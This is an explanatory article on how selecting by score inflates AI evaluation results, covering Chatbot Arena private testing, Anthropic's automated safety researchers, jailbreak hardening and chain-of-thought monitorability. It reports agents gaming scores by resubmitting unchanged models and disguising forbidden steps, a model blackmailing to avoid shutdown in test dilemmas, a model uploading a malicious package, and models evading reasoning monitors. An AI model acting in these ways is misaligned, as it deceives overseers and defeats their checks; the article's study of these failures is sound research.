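Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* how much private testing had preceded the release. They collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March and found 27 unnamed models from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. A developer could see each private version's score before choosing which to release, and the other scores stayed private.

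Singh and colleagues could not see those scores, so they do not establish that the experimental Maverick scored highest of the 27. The paper discloses that several of them work at Cohere, a competing developer with models on the leaderboard.

### Luck among equal versions

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each collects its own votes. Each score differs from the true value by chance, and the typical size of that difference is called the standard error. The highest of the 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value. Publishing it overstates the model's quality by that amount, even though the chosen version is no better than the others. This is the regressional effect, calculated for a specific number of candidates.

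Singh and colleagues tried the smallest version of this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The reported margins of error were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so chance could easily have produced the 17-point gap. Publishing the higher of two such scores would add about 6 points on average, and publishing the highest of 27 would add about 22.

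LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a difference in performance. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise.

In a second experiment, two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Both had done well on Cohere's internal tests. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

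### When the versions really differ

The size of the advantage depends on how much the versions differ. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer testing more and more versions. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place, but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The first figure requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27. LMArena argued that the spread of scores was arbitrary and the result depended entirely on it.

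LMArena ran its own simulation, based on real Arena data and assuming identical versions, and found a false gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 scores is about 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Ties, which the calculation ignores, would reduce this estimate. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, says the false gain shrinks as votes accumulate and distinguishes it from the real gain a developer makes by finding a better version.

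Both gains usually occur together. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 11. The winner's published score will be about 46 points above the average version's, of which about 35 points are real and 11 are luck.

LMArena considers the real part a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that the contest is unfair, because a developer that submits several versions can overtake one that submits a single version, even if its models are weaker on average. With the figures above, a developer whose versions are on average 30 points worse would still tend to rank higher. Its released model would in fact be the more popular of the two, but a reader who took the ranking as evidence that the developer trains better models would be wrong.

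"Real" here means only that voters would prefer the model again. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better on the Arena. A developer who picks the most popular of 27 versions is partly selecting for these features, even if they don't make the answers more useful.

Private testing also gives developers training data. Singh and colleagues received more than three times the share of user prompts when they had three versions on the site instead of one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Still, the experiment shows that a developer could use private tests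 to train models as well as to choose among them. Meta had customised its experimental version for human preference, so choosing the best of several versions probably does not fully explain its score.

### How far choice can move the result

Choosing by score changes how likely each version or answer is to come out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of this change. It is the natural logarithm of an outcome's probability after the choice divided by its probability before, averaged over the outcomes the choice produces. A divergence of one unit, called a nat, means that the chosen outcomes have become about 2.7 times as likely, on a geometric average.

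Wahi cites a result by Beirami and colleagues that choosing the highest-scoring of n answers changes a model's output by at most log n − (n−1)/n nats. For n = 27, outcomes at the very top of the scale become 27 times as likely, and log 27 is 3.3. But the winner is usually a little below the top, where the increase is smaller, which lowers the limit by 26/27, or 0.96, to about 2.3 nats. This is an average factor of 10. The same arithmetic applies to versions of a model if each is an independent draw from one training recipe.

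In the last column of the table below, one version in 100 has a fault that always earns it the top score.

| Versions tested | Overstatement if all are equal (standard errors) | Largest shift (nats) | Chance of choosing a faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.9 | almost 100% |

The overstatement and the shift both grow slowly with the number of versions tried, but the chance of choosing a faulty version grows almost in proportion to that number until the chance is large. Raising the chance from 1% to 24% accounts for only about 0.55 nats of shift, well within the limit for 27 versions. A small shift is enough because all of it is towards the highest scores, where the faulty versions are.

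Choosing among versions, unlike feedback, can't produce a version that wasn't already in the pool. As Wahi also points out, a scoring error that is the same for every candidate does no harm, because it leaves their order unchanged.

### Picking a checkpoint

Developers face the same choice within a single training run, because they save checkpoints along the way and have to pick one to release. Suppose a developer has kept an honesty test out of training and now uses it to pick the best of 27 checkpoints. Each checkpoint answers a separate set of 1,000 questions, and every checkpoint is honest 80% of the time. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the highest-scoring checkpoint scores about 82.5%. Its score overstates its honesty, even though the test did not influence the training of any checkpoint.

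The overstatement is smaller if all the checkpoints answer the same questions, because an easy set raises every score without changing which checkpoint is chosen. If the checkpoints share three-quarters of the variance in their errors in this way, the overstatement halves.

The winner would score 80% on average on a fresh set of 1,000 questions given to it alone. This one extra test restores the evidence, provided that the developer accepts the result. If the developer responds to a disappointing score by testing the runner-up, and then the next checkpoint, the second test becomes a filter too.

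Now suppose one checkpoint has learned to begin every answer by saying that it is honest, and the grader believes it. The checkpoint is honest 76% of the time but scores 86%, so it almost always wins. As with the judge that favoured certain words, testing on new questions doesn't help, because the checkpoint will score about 86% again. Finding the fault requires a measure that doesn't share it, such as checking the answers against records of what the model did.

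Alternatively, the developer could pick the checkpoint by its coding score and check the honesty score afterwards. This selection doesn't bias the honesty score as long as whatever raises coding scores is unrelated to the honesty test's errors. But suppose coding scores and those errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both graders favor confident answers. The best coder of 27 checkpoints will then have an honesty score that is too high by about one standard deviation of those errors, even though the honesty test played no part in the choice.

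### What the Arena changed

LMArena's main remedy was to measure the winner again. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena (2025) broadened this rule in its policy of 8 September, which now treats any score from anonymous testing as preliminary until there are "enough fresh votes", without specifying how many.

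New votes correct the winner's score more fully if the old votes are dropped. With 2,000 votes for each of 27 equally strong versions, the winner's score is about 16 points too high. Pooling another 2,000 votes with the first would reduce this bias to about 8 points, while a score based only on the new votes would not have it. LMArena says the bias fades as new votes come in, which suggests that it pools old and new votes.

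Fresh votes come from the same public, so they don't remove a preference for lists or emoticons. The leaderboard, now called Arena, tries to correct for this separately. Its *FAQ* says it extends the Bradley–Terry model with additional features for "style control". This corrects only for the features that someone has thought to include.

To prevent a repeat of the Maverick case, Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) requires developers whose models appear on the site shortly before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

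Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every private result permanently and to set a public limit on the number of versions, for example three at a time. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later edition of Arena's policy, still allows several versions, subject to capacity, and Arena shares their results only with the developer. LMArena has defended testing several versions as fair because any developer may do it, and says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025. Even with equal access, readers of the leaderboard can't tell how many versions a developer tried.

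### When misalignment is unrelated to the score

The Arena evidence doesn't concern alignment, but Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether choosing by score can make a model's behaviour worse in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself, often by fine-tuning it on its own answers. In some methods, the model writes several answers to a prompt and is trained on the one with the highest score, such as the one it is most confident in. The researchers applied seven methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

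They prove that if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, choosing the highest-scoring one increases misalignment, and choosing from more candidates increases it further. The choice reduces misalignment if higher-scoring answers are less often misaligned, and has no effect if misalignment is unrelated to the score.

To see which case applied, Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. Misalignment did not rise or fall steadily as the number increased. With only one candidate, and therefore no choice, misalignment fell by 17 points under one method and 22 under another, about as much as it did with more candidates. They also sorted answers into tenths by score. For most combinations of model and method, the rate of misalignment varied by less than 10 points across the tenths. In one example,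 from a larger model, it stayed between 47% and 56%, so even always choosing from the top tenth could have changed it by at most 9 points. Africa and Mani conclude that fine-tuning on the model's own answers, rather than the choice among them, probably caused most of the change.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, was an exception. Training on a single unscored answer to each prompt lowered it by only 0.7 points. Keeping the most confident of three answers raised it by 4.2 points, and choosing answers with a separate scoring model also raised it. Selection therefore seems to have affected sycophancy, although the differences are small and the models had acquired their faults artificially.

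Choosing a model by its score does not harm alignment if the high scorers in the pool are no more often misaligned than the rest. In that case, the score is also useless as evidence of alignment. A developer can safely use it to choose a model that codes well, but cannot use it to learn whether that model is honest.

Checking this by tenths, as Africa and Mani did, can miss a rare fault. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is misaligned and always gets the top score. Only 1% of the top tenth is misaligned, so the rate looks almost flat across the tenths. But the best of 16 candidates is misaligned 1.6% of the time, and the best of 1,000 is misaligned 63% of the time.

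## Safety fixes developed against a score: Anthropic's automated researchers

A developer who picks the best of 1,000 finished models is limited to what is already in the pool, but one who uses the scores to design the next model can go beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work this way on about 1,600 safety fixes for small language models. They hid some measures from the agents, so we can compare gains on a heavily used safety score with gains on other measures.

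### How the agents worked

The researchers chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training). For each failure they picked an open model of two to seven billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on that model in parallel, repeating these steps:

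1. Read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of everything the team had tried.
2. Propose a training method and write it up before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to an automated monitor, which rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Receive the scores from a separate evaluator, post them for the team, and start again.

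A run ended after 48 hours or when the scores stopped improving. No agent saw a test question, but all of them knew which benchmarks were used for scoring and how earlier methods had done on them. The benchmarks could still influence the methods through feedback, because each score could change the next proposal.

Three to five benchmarks counted towards the score for each failure. The evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 64% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 43% but the geometric mean is only 16%. A benchmark with no improvement reduces the score to zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

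### How much the scores rose

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking), with 67% for jailbreaks and 82% for deception. The teams tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure. On average, the best score reached about four-fifths of its final value in the first quarter of a run.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. Participants had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap.

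The human researchers could not revise their ideas, even when an idea helped on two benchmarks and scored zero because it did nothing on a third. The agents could make about 150 attempts per failure, and taking the best of so many noisy scores overstates their result. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

Other results suggest that the repeated scoring mattered more than the quality of the first idea. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. Agents that started from a human idea also did about as well as agents that chose their own.

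In an earlier experiment on using a weak model to teach a stronger one, people could also iterate. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* reports that two researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap in seven days. The agents reached 97% after five more days, but they worked a combined 800 hours.

### What the agents did not see

For each failure, the researchers held back one benchmark, stored it under a user account that the agents could not read, and consulted it only after the search. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method on the leaderboard did better on the held-back benchmark than the original model. Nobody had used these benchmarks to pick the methods, so the result is a fair test of whether the gains carried over.

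The researchers then took the leading methods, typically the top three, and selected the one with the best score on the held-out benchmark for further testing. This could have favoured a lucky method, but not by much. With about 200 questions, a score has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, and the best of three equally good methods would score about three points too high.

The selected methods also worked when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and tested them on the same held-out benchmark. A fluke in training the small model would probably not recur in the larger ones, but a quirk in the benchmark's questions or scoring could make the methods look effective on all of them.

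Petri was the measure not used to select methods. In this tool, one language model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test for up to five turns, and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The selected methods did better than the original models on almost every failure and conversation length. This is the study's cleanest evidence that the agents improved the models and not only their scores.

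The held-out benchmarks and the audits tested only a narrow kind of improvement. They looked for the same behaviour that the scored benchmarks had measured, in new settings. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark consisted of other games from the same collection. A model that stops lying under pressure might still lie when a user tells it to, which the researchers regard as a separate mechanism.

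### Gains on scored and unscored measures

The gains depended on how many benchmarks the agents had to satisfy. In a side experiment on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, a team of agents saw scores from only one benchmark. The researchers then tested the team's best method on three others.

| Benchmark | Did agents see scores from it? | Share of the gap closed |
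|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

InjecAgent was the held-out benchmark for prompt injection in the main study. If the researchers had looked only at InjecAgent, they would have concluded that the method worked generally. The two Tensor Trust results show that it did not, and the model got worse on one of them.

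A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Each of three teams of eight agents worked against a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three. Each team's winning method was then tested on three refusal benchmarks that had not been used to develop it. The average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale, so the methods worked only on one type of test.

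When the score included several benchmarks, the gains carried over better, though this did not hold all the way to the top of the leaderboard. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods at different ranks, with 100 conversations each. Lower audit scores indicate safer behavior.

| Method | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
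| One-tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Selected winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Between the bottom and the middle of the score range, methods with better scores also did much better on the audit. Above the middle, audit results differed little with score. The scored benchmarks still separated poor methods from decent ones after steering the whole search, which the strict claim would not lead us to expect. They seem to have become uninformative only among the better methods.

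The audits are too noisy to settle this. On deception, the winner was about 0.2 points worse than the middle method, with a margin of error of roughly 0.9 either way, so it could be somewhat safer. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for the flattening. The benchmarks may provide no further useful signal, the small models may already be nearly as safe as they can get, or safety may still be improving steadily, but too slowly to show up in four measurements.

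Changes in the score sometimes didn't match changes in the audit results. In two extra runs, a language model accepted only proposals that it judged unusual. On sycophancy, this raised the best score from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in the audits and was barely safer than the original model. On power seeking, the best score stayed at 41%, but the winning method was far safer in the audits.

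### How selection runs out

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and excluded them. Some agents had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method the study reports.

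Resubmitting an unchanged model and keeping the best score selects for measurement error, as does publishing the highest score among equally good versions on Chatbot Arena. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the best of 20 will be about 5.6 points too high on average.

A ban on resubmitting the same model doesn't solve the problem, because an agent may change a minor setting and try again in good faith. If the change hardly affects the model's behaviour, any difference in score is still mostly luck.

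Selecting by score therefore yields less real improvement as the methods become more alike. Suppose that early in a run, the methods' true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5. The best of 20 methods will score about 39 points above the average, and about 36 of those points will reflect true quality. Later, the agents try variations on one successful method. The noise is the same, but the standard deviation of true quality is now only 2 points. The best of 20 will score about 10 points above the average, and only about 1.4 of those points will reflect true quality.

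The agents' proposals became similar. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On jailbreaks, the researchers gave some teams five different human ideas to start from, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Selecting for lucky scores may therefore have contributed to the flat audit results among the top-scoring methods, although the study did not test this.

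More varied candidates can give a test real differences to find again, but they don't help with a fault the test cannot detect. To detect that fault, a developer needs another measure, and each held-out measure loses some of its independence when the developer uses its results to make a choice. Training can also put pressure on a held-out measure by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from Redwood Research, gives the example of honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Training on examples that superficially resemble honeypots may teach a model to recognise evaluations, even if the developer never trains on the honeypots themselves.

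### Defences against one kind of attack

Repeated fixing can also look complete because the attacks are too alike. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined a loop in which an attacker searches for jailbreaks while the developer trains the model to resist them. Within three rounds, the share of successful attacks fell to a level that met the study's definition of safe.

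But when models were hardened against only one of three attack methods (PAIR, Crescendo or AutoDAN), others still succeeded at double-digit rates. Training against several methods at once did not fully solve this. The researchers varied the share of harmless requests in the training data and checked each model for safety against direct attacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and resistance to other kinds of attack. No mixture passed all three checks. For two of the three possible pairs of checks, an auditor who ran only that pair would have approved models that were not robust.

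*CHASE* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a similar loop, in which an attacking model learns to beat the latest defence and its successes become training material for the next one. The gains carried over to five attack methods that the researchers had held out, though each round added less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the model's answers under those attacks fell from about 0.48 for the original model to 0.27 after one round, 0.16 after two and 0.115 after three.

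The two results are compatible. A defence that cut the success rate of an unfamiliar attack from 48% to 12% would be much better but would still fail at a double-digit rate. The source of the training attacks also matters. On one set of harmful requests, a defence trained on ready-made PAIR attacks reduced the harm from AutoDAN by only 13%, while the *CHASE* defence reduced it by 51%. An adaptive attacker is not enough, since the ICML study also used one, so the deciding factor may be the range of attacks it produces.

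### When another round improves the model

An experiment run by people rather than agents helps to distinguish a better model from a better score. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training it first on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well cut the rate of misbehaviour in the test from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and more data of that kind lowered it to about 1%.

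But training on close copies of the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They then tried training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. This training used about 1/28 as much data and worked equally well on the test and better in an audit.

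The researchers used the test to compare datasets in both cases, so the test influenced selection each time. But the datasets made different things easy to learn. A model trained on close copies of the test could improve by learning how to act in that type of scene. The advice conversations looked nothing like the test, so a model that trained on them and did well on the test had probably learned something more general.

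Another round therefore tends to improve quality when the easiest remaining way to raise the score is to fix the behaviour. Several dissimilar benchmarks help, because a trick that works on one is likely to fail on another. Developers also have to block shortcuts that work on all of them, most obviously refusing more requests. In the single-benchmark experiment on jailbreaks, methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark, compared with 29% for those they accepted.

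When Chen and colleagues used Petri itself as the score, the agents' highest-scoring submissions broke such a limit. Because the agents were optimising for the audit, the gains in these runs are weaker evidence than the audits in the main study. For a week, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best submission scored 48, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best one they accepted scored 21.6, and every submission in between failed the same check.

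The accepted winner barely passed the refusal check, which rejected a model if the whole 95% interval for its refusal rating lay above 1.024. The winner's interval began at 1.024. In a second run, on a model with 72 billion parameters, the winner passed by 0.001. Both models probably refuse more than they did before, because the search favoured submissions that used all of the increase in refusals that the check allowed.

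Something similar happened to general ability in the main study. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but with a few hundred questions per test they could catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, but all ten lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if the methods did no real harm and the errors were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Some of the failures shared an original model, so the errors were not fully independent, but real harm is still the more likely explanation.

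## Keeping the chain of thought out of training

Chen and colleagues kept some benchmarks from their agents by storing them under a separate user account. A model's chain of thought is harder to keep separate, because the model writes it during training, just before its answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer who wants to reserve the chain of thought as a check has to prevent every grader from reading it, even though it is in the same record as the answer being scored.

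### Why researchers want to reserve it

In March 2025, OpenAI explained that reasoning text is useful for oversight because a model that exploits a flaw in its task may write down that it is doing so. Checking the model's work alone can be impractical, since nobody can realistically check 10,000 lines of complex code by a programmer better than themselves. OpenAI also found that penalising a model for bad reasoning can remove that reasoning from the text while the bad behaviour continues.

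In later tests, OpenAI found that monitors did far worse when they saw only a model's actions and final answers than when they read its reasoning. Developers use the term monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

A monitor usually finds nothing, so its value depends on how much a clean record lowers the probability of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks, its reasoning reveals the misbehaviour in 80% of those, and the monitor never flags honest work. After a clean record, the probability of misbehaviour is about 2%. If training cuts the 80% to 10%, the probability after a clean record is about 9%, barely below the 10% base rate.

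Reasoning text also helps investigators after something has gone wrong. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Without the reasoning, investigators would not have known about this claim. The claim is weaker evidence of what the model believed if anything in training rewarded reasoning that sounds innocent.

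A model may write out its reasoning because it could not do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. Redwood Research thinks that training against the reasoning mostly changes the tendency. If so, a harmful plan that needs pages of calculation would remain visible, but the model might stop writing down a motive that takes one line to express.

### Reasoning that reached the graders by mistake

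As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice was to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. Because of this policy, ChatGPT users see summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. OpenAI expects that text its users read would be hard to keep out of supervision.

Developers have had trouble keeping to such a rule. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Redwood Research, an earlier error exposed the reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With Opus 4, the exposure seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid training on the reasoning.

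Redwood Research estimates that an inspector who read 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are exposed, the chance of finding none in 100 is about 1 in 4,000. But if only one in 10,000 is exposed, the inspector would miss the error 99% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that alters only the reasoning in randomly chosen records and checks whether the reward changes.

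In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a system to detect when reasoning was used in training, ran it over past training runs, and found that some graders had read the reasoning of several recent models. Until then, people had wrongly treated those models' reasoning as a check that had been kept out of training.

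OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that did not, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found no effect on the score.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepts this conclusion. It estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The rest remains because the measurements are coarse. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly. In that case, OpenAI's comparison could not have detected a 1% disagreement caused by the reasoning.

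A 1% effect could still matter because the training runs are so large. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. If the run contained ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a 1% effect on that share would distort the rewards for 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood Research thinks that many tokens may be more training than almost any experiment on the subject has used.

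The review also describes damage that the monitorability score would not detect. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning it without otherwise changing its reasoning. A monitor would probably still notice if the model planned something harmful, but the developer would have lost an early sign that the model's aims were wrong. Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 3% that the mistake suppressed such remarks.

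OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately applied training pressure to the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than had been affected in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, but points out that training may change rare remarks at a different rate.

### Routes that involve no grader

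Redwood Research warns against concentrating on these accidents, because two other routes may well matter more.

Training on visible answers can change a model's reasoning even if no grader reads that reasoning. A model rewarded for answers that look safe may learn to make its reasoning look safe too. The answer also depends on the reasoning that precedes it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to produce approved answers, training reinforces both. Researchers who demonstrated this spillover tried two remedies, which improved monitorability in two of three settings without making the models worse at their tasks.

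The strength of the spillover may depend on how sharply a model separates reasoning from answering. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that this is mainly due to ordinary training rather than the accidents. Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself, so training on their answers also trains some of their reasoning.

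Fine-tuning on model-written reasoning could also affect the chain of thought. Developers sometimes train a new model on text from an earlier one, and the new model may inherit any habit of leaving things out. Even if the earlier model's reasoning is sound, tidy examples may teach the new model that reasoning ought to look tidy. The evidence for this is thin. One researcher who saw versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training reported that their reasoning lacked the released model's extreme repetition of odd phrases, but the comparison does not establish which part of the training caused the difference.

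Finally, developers can choose training methods based on how the resulting reasoning looks. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and studies what affects it. What the developer selects for determines whether such evaluations protect the check. In the invented example below, a developer compares three methods.

| Method | Tasks with misbehaviour | Share of these that the reasoning reveals | Tasks flagged |
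|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| C | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |

A developer who picks the method with the fewest flags will choose B, which produces as much misbehaviour as A and conceals most of it. C is the best method but has the second-fewest flags. If the developer first rejected any method that revealed less than half of the misbehaviour, they would rule out B and choose C. But calculating the revealed share requires another way of finding misbehaviour, such as test tasks in which cheating leaves a trace in the code.

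### A decline in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI had reason to think that its models could not easily disguise their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests of whether models could follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Across more than 13 models, compliance ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, with most models below 10%. Models were much better at controlling their final answers.

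Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability overall, with lower scores than Sol at most output lengths.

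The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. If the flags came from monitors that relied on the reasoning, the drop could mean that the monitors missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. Suppose each model misbehaves 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 cases from Sol but only 40 from Astra. The flags would halve even though behaviour had not improved. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, and a test that checks directly whether a model stayed within its permissions doesn't have this weakness. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

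Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what caused the decline. One possible cause is Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers several times and so allow more computation between written words. A model built this way may write down less of its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that the technique alarmed several safety experts because they feared other companies would copy and extend it until models' reasoning was completely opaque, not because it necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. If the architecture is responsible, the reasoning became less informative even though no grader, fine-tuning set or developer selected on it.

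Marcus's *Red Alert* (2026) compares OpenAI's direction with a 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote. The paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), an EU code of practice turns this request into a filing to the regulator. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

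### The dispute over training on monitors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, agrees with Nanda that all training relies on proxies. He therefore sees no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on reasoning. But he insists that developers keep some test and never train on it or anything remotely similar, so that they can argue that the model has not learned to fool it. He considers the chain of thought the best candidate and would like several such tests. Fortune reports that after Astra's release he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, since other companies might go further than OpenAI.

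The 2026 essay that took up MacDermott's argument is more favourable to training on proxies, possibly including some that read the reasoning. It still favours holding some detectors back, but suggests that a developer might be able to train against all of them if they are strong and different enough. Getting past every detector may then be harder to learn than behaving well, which would make good behaviour a much more likely result than hidden misbehaviour.

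A developer who trains on a proxy also has gentler options than a penalty. The essay suggests that when a monitor finds a fault, the developer could work out which general principle the model broke and teach the model that principle. It also cites Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that rewarding certain properties of the reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability as long as that reward doesn't conflict with the reward for the answer. A reward for clear English might therefore be harmless. A penalty for mentioning a forbidden shortcut is riskier if the shortcut still raises the score, because the model can then get the higher score and avoid the penalty only by using the shortcut without mentioning it.

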